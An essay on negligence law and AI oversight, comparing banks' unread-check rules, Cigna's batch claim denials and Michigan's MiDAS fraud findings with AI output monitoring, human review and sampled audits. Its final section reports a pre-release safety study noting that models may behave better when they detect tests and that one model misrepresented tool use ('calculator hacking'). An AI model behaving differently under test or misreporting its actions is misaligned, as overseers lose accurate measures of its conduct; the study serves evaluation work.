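Calvo worried about checks that nobody examined. In the New York case, the clerks at Manufacturers Hanover compared every check with the customer's signature card, but the bank still lost the case. A clerk got through about 4,200 checks in a four-hour shift, which left at most four seconds for each. The bank paid 37 forged checks drawn on Putnam Rolling Ladder's account. In the same period it paid five more with only one signature, although the company's instructions required two. The trial judge found that the clerks'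 workload prevented "any realistic chance of detecting forgeries". Kaye accepted that evidence and awarded Putnam its entire remaining loss of $43,737.

At that speed, three four-hour shifts could have covered all of Oak Park's checks on its busiest day. A rule requiring only that somebody look at each check would have been easy to follow and nearly useless. The better test is whether the procedure has a realistic chance of finding the harm.

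Manufacturers Hanover offered no evidence about how other banks examined checks. Kaye held that a bank that wants to rely on industry practice has to prove it, because the bank knows its own methods and can compare them with other banks' methods more easily than a customer can. AI companies have the same advantage over the people who sue them. Mark Walters lost his negligence claim against OpenAI partly because he had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in its position would have done. Under Kaye's approach, a claimant still has to prove carelessness, but can use any evidence that the procedure was unreasonable and doesn't first have to show what the rest of the industry does.

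### Custom and the tugs without radios

The leading American case on how much a trade's custom counts is *The T. J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932). In March 1928, two tugs, the Montrose and the Hooper, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather, then met a gale off New Jersey, where two barges sank. Neither tug had a working radio receiver. The trial judge found that with one, the crews would have received a storm warning in time to take shelter, and he held the tugs' owner partly liable.

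Hand's court upheld that decision. He accepted that reasonable prudence is usually, but not always, the same as common prudence, because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". He also wrote that some precautions are so imperative "that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, a database entry on the case, shows later courts repeating that sentence.

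The early check cases fit this rule, though the Code helped banks by treating following "general banking usage" as prima facie ordinary care. That was enough unless the customer proved the usage "unreasonable, arbitrary or unfair". Breyer cited The T. J. Hooper to explain that Zapata could have challenged the whole industry's practice if it had brought evidence.

The tug owner had failed to adopt a new device, while the banks had adopted one and dropped an old precaution to save money. An AI company that has people read few of its outputs looks more like the banks. A company that runs no monitor, although good ones are available at a reasonable price, looks more like the tug owner, and it would not be excused merely because its competitors ran none either.

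### The 1990 rewrite of the Code

A sentence added to the Uniform Commercial Code's definition of ordinary care in 1990 settled most of the dispute. The text is in *Uniform Commercial Code Provisions on Checking*, an appendix to a National Consumer Law Center handbook. Under the added sentence, when a bank processes checks by machine, "reasonable commercial standards do not require the bank to examine the instrument" as long as the failure to examine it does not violate the bank's own prescribed procedures and those procedures do "not vary unreasonably from general banking usage".

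The drafters rejected, in their official comment, decisions that treated a failure to look at signatures as negligence in itself. In their view, a bank should not have to share a loss only because it had automated its work to handle "the great volume of items at a lower cost to all customers". They also said the clause had a narrow effect, since it matters only in the small percentage of cases in which the customer's failure to read its statements led to the loss. They added in a separate comment that a customer could still prove that a bank's procedures were "unreasonable, arbitrary, or unfair".

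In return, the revised section on statements, 4-406, gives customers up to 30 days instead of 14 before they lose the right to recover for later forgeries by the same person. If the customer and the bank were both careless, and the bank's carelessness substantially contributed to the loss, they now divide the loss according to how much each contributed. But a customer who does not report a forgery within a year cannot recover for it, even if the bank was careless.

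The clause is still in the California Code (2025). Illinois, where Wilder sued, has also adopted it, in *810 ILCS 5/3-103* (Illinois General Assembly). New York keeps its own versions of the two articles on checks, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *New York Emerging Technologies Amendments to the New York Uniform Commercial Code* (2026).

### How later courts used the clause

Under the new wording, courts have given custom far more weight than Hand did. In *Story Road Flea Market, Inc. v. Wells Fargo Bank, N.A.* (Mihara, 1996), a California appeals court considered more than 100 forged checks that had cost a flea market $255,762. Wells Fargo's system selected checks for examination by amount, origin and whether their numbers were out of sequence. Staff examined every check over $50,000 but only about 1% of checks overall. The customer's expert called this commercially unreasonable. The court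 held that his opinion was irrelevant because he had not shown that other banks in the area did anything different.

The flea market had also argued that there was no industry standard to compare Wells Fargo with, because each bank keeps its system secret. The court still accepted the bank's sworn statements that its procedures matched general practice. Mihara held that the drafters' comment about unreasonable, arbitrary or unfair procedures could help customers in other kinds of lawsuit, but not in one about forged signatures that the customer had failed to report. That reading is hard to reconcile with the comment, which the drafters attached to the definition of ordinary care.

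Minnesota's highest court went further in a case where a credit union compared no signatures. Randall Stowell's neighbour stole his checks, forged 50 of them and took the account statements out of his mailbox. Stringer (1997), in *Stowell v. Cloquet Co-Op Credit Union*, says that the credit union processed about a million transactions a day, which seems a lot for a local institution. Stowell complained several times that his statements were missing, and in August 1993 he told a vice president that he had received no mail from the credit union for some time. A jury blamed the credit union for three quarters of that month's loss. The court overturned the finding because an expert had testified that all Minnesota banks and credit unions processed checks the same way, and Stowell had no evidence that the credit union had departed from commercial standards.

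Both courts described the test as one of "professional negligence", which is judged by procedures in the industry instead of by what a reasonable person would have done. In Ohio, the chief executive of a bank that compared no signatures on checks under $10,000 was asked in testimony why it had chosen that figure, and he answered, "Just a standard used in the industry." Young (2003), in *Rdh Enterprises v. Farmers Merchants*, treated the answer as evidence of ordinary care. The bank did not have to show, as the Rhode Island bank had, what the threshold saved or how many forgeries it let through.

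Banks do not win these cases automatically. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent a case against NationsBank back for further proceedings because the record did not show whether the bank had used ordinary care. But a customer who can prove only that nobody looked at the check will usually lose under the clause.

### What carries over to AI

The banks' thresholds are easiest to copy for AI agents that spend money. A payment has an amount, just as a check does, so a company can require a person to approve any payment above $1,000. It can also require approval for other actions that software can recognise, such as deleting a database. Written answers are harder to sort. The bank's machine only had to compare two numbers, but an AI company's software has to judge what an answer is about and how much damage it could do, and it will sometimes classify a dangerous answer as harmless.

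People who want to do harm may also learn where the threshold is. The Illinois bookkeeper kept all 42 of her checks below $1,000, although nothing in the opinions shows that she knew the bank's limit. Someone who wants dangerous instructions from a chatbot can split the request into questions that each look innocent. Under Calvo's proposal, no kind of output is completely safe to abuse, because every output has some chance of being examined.

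The Oregon court's requirement that the procedure relate to the harm is also useful. Western Bank's computer screened small checks for holds and stop-payment orders but not for forgeries. Likewise, an AI company might have a good filter for weapons instructions but none for wrong drug doses. It should not be able to answer a claim about a wrong dose by describing its weapons filter. But even a very poor filter for wrong doses would meet the Oregon test, so a court would also need to apply the New York requirement of a realistic chance of success.

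The Rhode Island bank's defence shows what evidence a company should have when it stops reviewing items individually. The bank could say what individual review had cost, what it had lost to forgeries before the change, and what it expected to lose afterwards. An AI company could estimate how many harmful outputs it would miss by having people review a batch that its automated system has already screened, and counting the harmful ones that only the people caught. If they found hardly any, the company could easily defend leaving that kind of output unread.

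### Where the comparison fails

The most important difference is that banks are strictly liable by default. Even under the 1990 clause, a bank generally has to refund a forged check if the customer was not careless and reports it promptly. The clause affects who pays only when the customer could have stopped the losses and did not. People injured by an AI output who sue in negligence have no such right to a refund. If a court excused an AI company because nobody reads outputs at that scale, the injured people would bear the whole loss, even if they could not have prevented it.

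A $1,000 threshold also keeps the loss from any one unread forged check below $1,000. If one small check in 100,000 were forged, reading them all would prevent less than one cent of loss per check. Losses can still add up across checks, and the flea market lost a quarter of a million dollars in amounts under $10,000. An AI company has no similar limit on the harm from a single unread answer. An answer that its software classified as routine may contribute to somebody's death, and the company has to include such cases in its estimate of the expected loss, however rare.

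Bank customers receive a list of every payment, and they know which checks they signed. Kaye gave this as the reason for making them review the list. Kaye reasoned that a good forgery may fool a careful clerk, but customers should know whether they meant to pay the person named. A chatbot user sees the answer but often asked because he did not know the right one. A third party such as Walters may never see the answer. If the person reading the output is misusing it, he won't report himself, just as the dishonest bookkeeper wouldn't.

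The losses in the check cases were money, which a bank can repay with interest. A wrong payment by an AI agent may be just as easy to reverse. An injury is harder to reverse, so a company has reason to spend more on preventing injuries than on preventing losses it can refund in full.

Finally, the excuse for banks came from legislatures. Until 1990 judges disagreed about whether a bank could leave most checks unread. The states that adopted the clause settled the question for banks, in a revision that also introduced longer deadlines and shared losses. An AI company in an ordinary negligence suit has no such clause. The court would apply the rule from The T. J. Hooper, under which the company can offer industry practice as evidence and the claimant can reply that the whole industry is careless. AI companies that keep their monitoring secret will find it harder than Wells Fargo did to show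 that they follow a custom, and without a statute no court has to defer to one.

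## What counts as human review, and how much it catches

A company that cannot have people read all its AI outputs may still have them read some, such as the answers its monitor flags or the larger payments its agents propose. If one of those outputs hurts someone, the company will say that a person reviewed it. That may not protect the company. In the New York check case, the bank lost although its clerks had looked at every signature.

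### Three conditions

Individual review deserves the name only if the reviewer

- sees the material needed to judge the item,
- has the time and competence to judge it, and
- can change the result.

If a person signs off on an item without meeting all three conditions, the review is nominal. The bank's clerks had the right material and could presumably have stopped a check, but they had only seconds for each one.

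Legal scholars often use a broader definition. *Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) adopts Crootof, Kaminski and Price's definition of a "human in the loop" as anyone "involved in a single, particular decision made in conjunction with an algorithm". This also includes nominal reviewers, so the definition is useful for describing who took part in a decision but not for deciding whether anyone took care over it.

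Reviewers often need more than the output to meet the first condition. A reviewer can recognise instructions for making a bomb by reading them. But nobody could have told from ChatGPT's summary alone that Mark Walters had never been the treasurer of the Second Amendment Foundation, and nobody can check a drug dose without knowing something about the patient. If a company shows its reviewers only the text, they can check only for harms that are visible in it.

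### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx to process claims for common tests and treatments. It checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna considers the procedure acceptable. ProPublica reported that when it was not, the company's doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. According to internal records, they denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000, which would take about 40 hours at that speed. A former Cigna doctor said that 50 denials took ten seconds.

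On this account the doctors were competent, but their review was nominal because they had neither the material nor the time to do more. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told the trade publication InsuranceNewsNet that PxDx is a simple, industry-standard process that uses no AI or algorithm. It also said that patients have already been treated before the review, and that most pay nothing extra even if Cigna denies the claim (Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*).

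Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Their insurance plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors did decide, since they were the ones using PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the plain language of the plan does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also wrote that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

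The 1.2 seconds is an allegation that nobody has yet proved in court. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case has to assume that the claimants' account is true. Three of the six claimants could not challenge PxDx because Cigna had unrebutted evidence that it had not used the system on their claims. A fourth left the case in August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two. Later that month, the two sides proposed in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) to finish arguing in March 2027 about whether the case can proceed as a class action. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

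The ruling also rests on a promise in the plan, and most people injured by an AI output would not have such a promise. The ruling is most relevant to AI companies that tell customers a person checks certain outputs.

Cigna could make a better argument for PxDx by defending the list instead of the signatures. Dr Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, and his team drew up the list of acceptable pairs in advance, and applying a sound list to every claim might be a careful process even if nobody opens a file. To show that, Cigna would need to know how often the list is wrong. It could not learn much about this from appeals, since it estimated in one document that only 5% of patients would appeal. One patient who did appeal, a doctor himself, wanted Cigna to pay $350 for a test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient's records showed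 no earlier deficiency, which the patient could hardly have documented without a test. An outside reviewer then read the records and found the test justified.

Before PxDx, Cigna also left small claims unread, but it paid them, because examining a claim could cost more than the claim was worth. Under PxDx, patients pay for the mistakes that result from not reading claims. A company that leaves items unread is much easier to defend when it pays for the resulting mistakes itself, as a bank does when it refunds forged checks.

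### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect benefits fraud. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by Fast Enterprises LLC* describes how it worked. When an employer's records conflicted with a claimant's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. The software could not determine intent, but it recorded a finding of intentional fraud if the claimant did not reply within 10 or 14 days, or chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if she wrote that she had not meant to mislead anyone. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could collect from tax refunds and wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, who had not answered her questionnaire, received a bill for $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty.

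Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that in the state's first check of MiDAS's findings, 93% were wrong, the figure that made the system notorious. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the counts, 20,965 out of 22,427. The agency later finished checking all the findings that claimants had not appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) separates the findings the computer made alone from those it referred to an investigator.

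| Fraud findings checked | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, first batch | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer alone, final count | 40,195 | 85% |
| Referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Investigators seem to have helped, though the cases that reached them may have been different to begin with. But a 44% reversal rate for fraud findings is still very bad. Most of the claimants whose findings were reversed had been overpaid but had not intended fraud, and the software could not determine intent.

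The staff could make a finding themselves, but they applied the same decision rules as the computer, which treated a failure to reply as fraud. They also used its assumptions about wages. According to an interim count in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), 72% of the reversals in cases with some staff involvement arose because the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Averaging made someone who worked for six weeks and then lost the job appear to have been working while claiming benefits, and an examiner who followed the method correctly would have repeated the error.

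So a reviewer who can only confirm that the software applied its rules does not meet the third condition. The agency's consultant, CSG, had proposed something better, with an examiner reviewing each decision the system recommended. But examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the system, and busy people tend to choose the option with fewer steps.

The US Labor Department told Michigan in September 2015 that an automated system may not make fraud findings, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. The state agency had switched off the automatic findings the month before, after staff warned its director that the system was finding fraud too often. Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. If "solely" requires only that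 a person take part, a nominal reviewer would satisfy the ban.

Few officials faced consequences for any of this. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (Sutton, 2023), a federal appeals court ruled for the two supervisors still in the case because the remaining claimants had not shown a violation of clearly established law. That test protects public officials, and an AI company could not normally rely on it in a negligence suit.

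### Can an algorithm do the considering?

In the Cigna and Michigan cases, software did what the law called for a person to do. A copyright case about a home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song raised the possibility that software might be enough. Universal Music had asked YouTube to remove the video, and the child's mother, Stephanie Lenz, sued. She argued that Universal had not considered whether the video was "fair use", meaning a use of copyrighted work that the law permits without the owner's consent.

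In September 2015 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that copyright owners must consider fair use before sending a takedown notice. The court also said, "without passing judgment", that computer algorithms appeared to be a valid and good-faith way to process large amounts of content (quoted in *9th Circuit Sides With Fair Use in Dancing Baby Takedown Case*, on Eric Goldman's blog). Software could make a "first cut" and people could review the little that remained, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *9th Circuit Retcons Its Dancing Baby Fair Use Decision* (2016).

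Six months later the court amended its opinion in *Lenz v. Universal Music Corp* (2016). Fish & Richardson's *Ninth Circuit Issues Amended Opinion in Dancing Baby DMCA Notice and Takedown* reports that the court removed almost two pages, including the passage about algorithms and a statement that the owner's consideration "need not be searching or intensive". The court kept the duty to consider fair use, as WilmerHale's *"Dancing Baby" Decision Affects DMCA Notice-and-Takedown Provision* (2016) notes. The amended opinion neither approves nor rejects using algorithms, and a company that cites the 2015 passage in its defence is relying on withdrawn text.

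A duty to "consider" something is also a weak way to require human judgment. The post on Goldman's blog describes a hypothetical copyright owner who testifies that he thought about fair use and decided it probably did not apply. That might have been enough under the original opinion, even though a well-tested program could easily have done a better job.

### What attentive reviewers miss

Reviewers who meet all three conditions still miss things, and they miss a larger share when what they are looking for is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with people searching for targets in artificial baggage scans. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that the participants missed 7% of the targets when half the scans contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

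Other researchers have found the effect with simple shapes, letters, skin lesions, mammograms and road hazards. Training does not remove it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that radiologists and US airport screeners show it too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* surveys earlier results and reports that untrained people missed 40% or more of the targets in some experiments where at most a tenth of the images had one.

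People miss rare targets partly because they become quicker to answer "nothing there" when they keep finding nothing. They may also want stronger evidence before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) examines this change by combining the results of earlier experiments. Boredom also matters. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 members of the public searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and the paper attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

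Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including making people slow down and having them search in pairs, and only one raised detection. It inserted bursts of trials in which targets were common and participants learned whether they had been right, but it also raised false alarms. A company can copy this by planting known harmful outputs among those its reviewers see. The planted items also measure the reviewers' recall, which may be the better reason to use them. According to its full title, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that such items did no better than having two people read each scan.

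These experiments used pictures, and checking an answer for false statements is a different task, so the exact miss rates may not carry over, though the direction of the effect probably does. Harmful AI outputs are also likely to be much rarer than 1%. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cases of breast cancer per 1,000 women screened in North America, which is thousands of times the rate of a harm that occurs once in a million outputs.

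A monitor helps a reviewer by raising the share of harmful outputs among those the reviewer reads. In the invented example described earlier, only 0.1% of all outputs were harmful, but about 8% of the flagged ones were, so a reviewer who reads only flagged outputs will find harmful ones fairly often. Both can still miss harmful outputs. If the monitor flags 90 of 100 harmful outputs and the reviewer recognises 70% of those 90, the company stops 63. Adding a reviewer spares harmless outputs that the monitor flagged by mistake, but it cannot increase the number of harmful outputs caught unless the reviewer also reads outputs the monitor passed.

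### Agreeing with the machine

Reviewers of AI outputs usually see the machine's conclusion before they reach their own. The tendency to accept that conclusion even when the evidence contradicts it is called automation bias. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) measured it in 27 radiologists, who rated mammograms after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggested rating was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%.

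These radiologists met all three conditions. They could see the scans, had the skill to read them and were free to disagree, but the wrong suggestions still misled many of them. A company can reduce the problem by having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's. This takes longer because reviewers can't just skim the machine's answer to see whether they agree. When the output itself is under review, as with an AI-written diagnosis, reviewers can form their own judgment first only by working through the case from the beginning.

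### How American law treats cervical smears

US law has dealt with these problems in detail for cervical smears. A technician uses a microscope to search a slide with many thousands of cells for any that could mean cancer. Most slides are normal, and when a technician misses an abnormal one, the patient is told that her result is normal. After newspaper reports in 1987 about laboratories that rushed the work, Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988.

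The regulations under that law cap the number of slides one person may examine at 100 in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, or an average of just under five minutes per slide. The cap keeps employers who want more output from cutting the time that careful reading needs. It is an absolute maximum and not a target, and supervisors must set a limit for each technician based on performance and reassess it at least every six months. At 100 a day, the Cigna doctor who denied 121,000 claims in two months would have needed almost five years. The doctor worked about 30 times faster than the cap would allow, and although many claims are easier to judge than a smear, they are hardly 30 times easier.

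The laboratory must also have a qualified person re-examine at least 10% of the cases that technicians called negative, and finish before it reports those results. The sample must include some randomly chosen cases and some from women at high risk. This requirement applies to negatives because nobody would otherwise look at them again, whereas a pathologist already reviews suspicious slides. If a patient is later found to have cancer or a serious precancerous change, the laboratory must also re-examine her negative slides from the previous five years.

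Rescreening saves few patients directly. Suppose 100 of 10,000 slides are abnormal and the technicians catch 80. The other 20 are among the 9,920 slides they called negative. A random 10% of those would include about two of the abnormal slides, and the second reader may miss one. The main benefit is that the laboratory learns how much its technicians miss and which of them need a lower limit or more training.

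An AI company could cheaply adopt both rules for the outputs it has people review, by capping how many items a reviewer handles in a day and having a second person re-examine a share of the items the first approved. The right cap would depend on the task, since a reviewer can judge a threat in seconds but may need half an hour for a legal argument. The smear rules also show that a legislature can regulate the quality of review without waiting for courts to decide what was reasonable in each case.

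### How much "a human reviewed it" should count

The case for human review is strongest where the software lacks information that a person can get. MiDAS could not distinguish a lie from a mistake on a form, but an investigator who telephoned the claimant might have. People can also notice that a system is behaving oddly, as the Michigan staff eventually did. Even an imperfect reviewer may be worth paying for. In the earlier drug-dose example, reviewers were worth their cost if they caught more than about 7% of the errors.

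Critics do not deny this, but they doubt that laws requiring human review produce such reviewers. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do the job these policies give them. Worse, he argued, the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms. He would require agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they use a system. Crootof, Kaminski and Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), object that lawmakers often add a person without deciding what that person is for. A person needs time and information to correct errors, but not to take the blame for them.

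Tschider worries most that a company can avoid blame by arguing that the person in the loop, not the product, caused the injury. Companies also use contracts to make their customers supervise AI that the customers cannot understand, so that "humans have become the safety in otherwise unsafe systems". She would shift liability to the people outside the loop who design, train and test the product.

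Green's proposal translates well into negligence law. A company that relies on human review should have to show that the review worked, with records of what its reviewers saw, how long they took and how many errors they caught in planted or re-examined outputs. How often they overruled the machine is harder to interpret, because a reviewer who never disagrees may have an excellent system or may not be reading. The company can find out which by slipping in outputs it knows are wrong. If it has never tried this, its human review should count for very little.

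## What a sampled audit can establish

A company can also have people read a random sample of outputs to estimate how often the system errs in the outputs nobody reads. The audit will rarely catch the particular output that injures someone, but it can supply the probability P in the Hand formula.

An audit needs a random draw to estimate the error rate across all traffic, because the draw gives every output a known chance of selection. A manager who spot-checks whatever looks interesting learns only about those outputs. Complaints come from users who noticed a harm and reported it, so they leave out people who believed a wrong answer and people like Mark Walters, who was not the user. A test suite, a fixed set of prompts that developers try on a model, often consists of hard cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that error rates on its difficult prompts "are not representative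 of average production traffic". Spot checks, complaints and test suites cannot give the overall rate, but a careful company still needs them because they can reveal faults that a random sample would miss.

### From the draw to the interval

The company first has to define the harm precisely enough that two people reading the same output would usually agree on whether it contains that harm. "Bad medical advice" is too vague, while "a dose above the maximum on the drug's label" is workable. If the definition changes between audits, the company can't compare their results.

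It then draws outputs at random from a list of all of them. The estimate applies only to outputs on the list, so the company should report the audit's coverage, which is the share of traffic the audit can reach. A grader, either a person or an AI model, labels each sampled output harmful or harmless. The grader often needs the whole conversation, because an answer that looks innocent alone may complete a dangerous set of instructions.

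If k of the n sampled outputs are harmful, the estimated rate is p̂ = k/n. The usual approximate 95% interval around it is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

Suppose the graders find 20 harmful outputs among 10,000. The estimated rate is 0.2%, with an interval from about 0.11% to 0.29%. If the service produces a billion outputs a year, between 1.1 million and 2.9 million of them are probably harmful. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of audits. The formula becomes unreliable when the count is very small, and when the count is zero it wrongly gives an interval from zero to zero. Statisticians use exact methods in these cases.

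### Finding no harm

A sample with no harmful outputs still leaves room for some in the rest of the traffic. If the true rate is p, the chance that all n sampled outputs are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The zero-event bound is the highest rate still consistent, at a stated confidence, with a sample in which nobody found any harm. At 95% confidence, it is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

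If graders find nothing wrong in a random sample of n outputs, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful outputs is about 3/n, where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A company whose graders read 3,000 outputs and found nothing wrong can rule out only rates above 0.1%, at that confidence level. At a rate of 0.1%, a billion outputs would include a million harmful ones. The true number may be far lower, but the audit can't establish that.

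The table assumes that the graders make no mistakes, take a minute for each output and earn $20 an hour.

| Outputs read, none harmful | Zero-event bound | Harmful outputs possible in a billion | Cost of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100,000 | $10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10,000 | $100,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1,000 | $1 million |

The bound hardly depends on how many outputs the service produces, as long as the sample is a small fraction of them. A sample of 3,000 gives the same 0.1% bound for a service with a million outputs, which means up to 1,000 of them could be harmful. A larger company therefore has to read more outputs to rule out the same number of injuries, but it can spread the cost over more outputs. Even the $1 million audit costs a tenth of a cent per output at a billion outputs a year. Harms much rarer than one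 in a million require other methods because reading enough outputs becomes too expensive.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Graders miss some harmful outputs and wrongly flag some harmless ones. If the grader's recall is R and its false positive rate is F, the share of outputs it flags, q, combines the harmful outputs it catches with the harmless ones it gets wrong:

q = pR + (1 − p)F.

Solving for the true rate gives

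p = (q − F)/(R − F).

Suppose the company uses the monitor from the earlier invented example as its grader. It had 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and it flagged 1,089 of 100,000 outputs. Without a correction, the company would report that 1.09% of its outputs were harmful. The formula gives (0.01089 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01), or 0.1%, which was the true rate.

When harm is rare, a small error in the false positive rate can change the corrected estimate a lot. If the rate were 1.05% instead of 1%, the estimate would fall from 0.1% to 0.04%, and at 1.1% it would be negative. Measuring the false positive rate to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 150,000 harmless outputs with reliable labels. It usually takes less work to have people read the 1,089 flagged outputs and discard the false alarms. Dividing the 90 confirmed cases by the 90% recall gives an estimate of 100 harmful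 outputs in 100,000, which is also 0.1%.

The company still has to know the grader's recall. It can test the grader on outputs already known to be harmful, but those may be easier to recognise than the ones it has never found. Recall also changes the zero-event bound to 3/(nR). If graders who catch 70% of harmful outputs find none in a sample of 3,000, the true rate could be as high as 0.14%.

### Sampling more where the stakes are higher

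A simple random sample mostly contains ordinary outputs. If 1% of a service's billion outputs give drug doses, a sample of 10,000 will include only about 100 of them. Even if all 100 are correct, as many as 3% of the dose answers could be harmful, or 300,000 in all.

Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the traffic into groups, called strata, and drawing a separate random sample from each. The company could read 5,000 dose answers and 5,000 others. If it found no harmful dose answers, the bound on harmful ones would fall to 0.06%, or 6,000 answers. But the company would know less about the remaining traffic, because it would read about half as many of those outputs.

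To estimate the overall rate, the company must weight each stratum by its share of traffic. Suppose that 25 of the 5,000 sampled dose answers are harmful, and 1 of the 5,000 other answers. Pooling the samples gives 26 in 10,000, or 0.26%. This is about ten times too high, because dose answers make up half the sample but only 1% of the traffic. The weighted estimate is 0.01 × 0.5% + 0.99 × 0.02%, or about 0.025%.

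An AI company can examine every output in some strata, as the Rhode Island bank did with its larger checks. But the audit doesn't cover any stratum from which the company reads nothing.

### Auditing a model before its release

An ordinary audit examines outputs that have already reached users. In June 2026, OpenAI published a way to estimate a model's rate of misbehaviour before release, which it calls deployment simulation (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, after software has removed identifying information, and cuts each one off just after a user's message. The new model writes the next answer. Automated graders check these answers for known kinds of misbehaviour, and another automated process looks for new kinds. After the release, the same graders examine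 real traffic, which shows how accurate the forecast was.

Realistic conversations also make it harder for the model to tell that it is being tested, which matters because a model may behave better during a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled about 5% of the real conversations as tests, along with about 5% of the simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those from traditional test suites.

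The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The main trial forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 categories, such as hateful content and lying about tool use. The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and covered only categories of disallowed content. The other assumed each rate would match the previous model's. The counts for direction cover three releases.

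| Test | Simulation | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted the direction of changes of at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%), Challenging Prompts |
| Predicted the direction of all changes | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27, Challenging Prompts |
| Better forecast of GPT-5.4's rate | 6 of 9 categories | 3 of 9, Challenging Prompts |
| Better forecast of GPT-5.4's rate | 11 of 20 categories | 9 of 20, previous rate |

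The result most favourable to the simulation, 92% against 54%, rests on few cases, because the two methods differed on only five of the 13 large changes. Three of those five concerned extremist content, where no model had failed on any of the Challenging Prompts, so the prompts predicted no change.

The simulation's average error across the 20 categories was no lower than that of assuming nothing would change, and Williams and colleagues report that the result did not support their main hypothesis (p = 0.66). They attribute this partly to GPT-5.4 behaving much like its predecessor in many categories. In the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, the simulation was closer than the no-change assumption in eight. A company that already audits its traffic can therefore forecast a similar model's behaviour fairly well without a simulation, but only by assuming that the new model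 is similar. The simulation is most useful for detecting when the new model behaves differently.

The study's procedure deserves some trust. The researchers registered their hypotheses and first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, but before looking at the real rates, they revised the forecasts because they had improved the simulation. They later found two errors in the comparison methods' figures, and correcting them made the simulation look worse. Its advantage over the Challenging Prompts in forecasting rates is still statistically significant (p = 0.047), but the researchers say this no longer counts as a confirmatory result because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

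### How far off the forecasts were

The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000. This is accurate enough for many decisions under the Hand formula, because the cost of a precaution and the expected harm it prevents often differ by a much larger factor.

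The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, wrong by a factor of 21, was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2. The previous model's rate had been 11, so the rate roughly tripled when the simulation had predicted a large fall. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real systems, and estimate that without those differences the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Calculator hacking is fairly harmless, but a 21-fold error in a forecast of dangerous medical advice would be serious.

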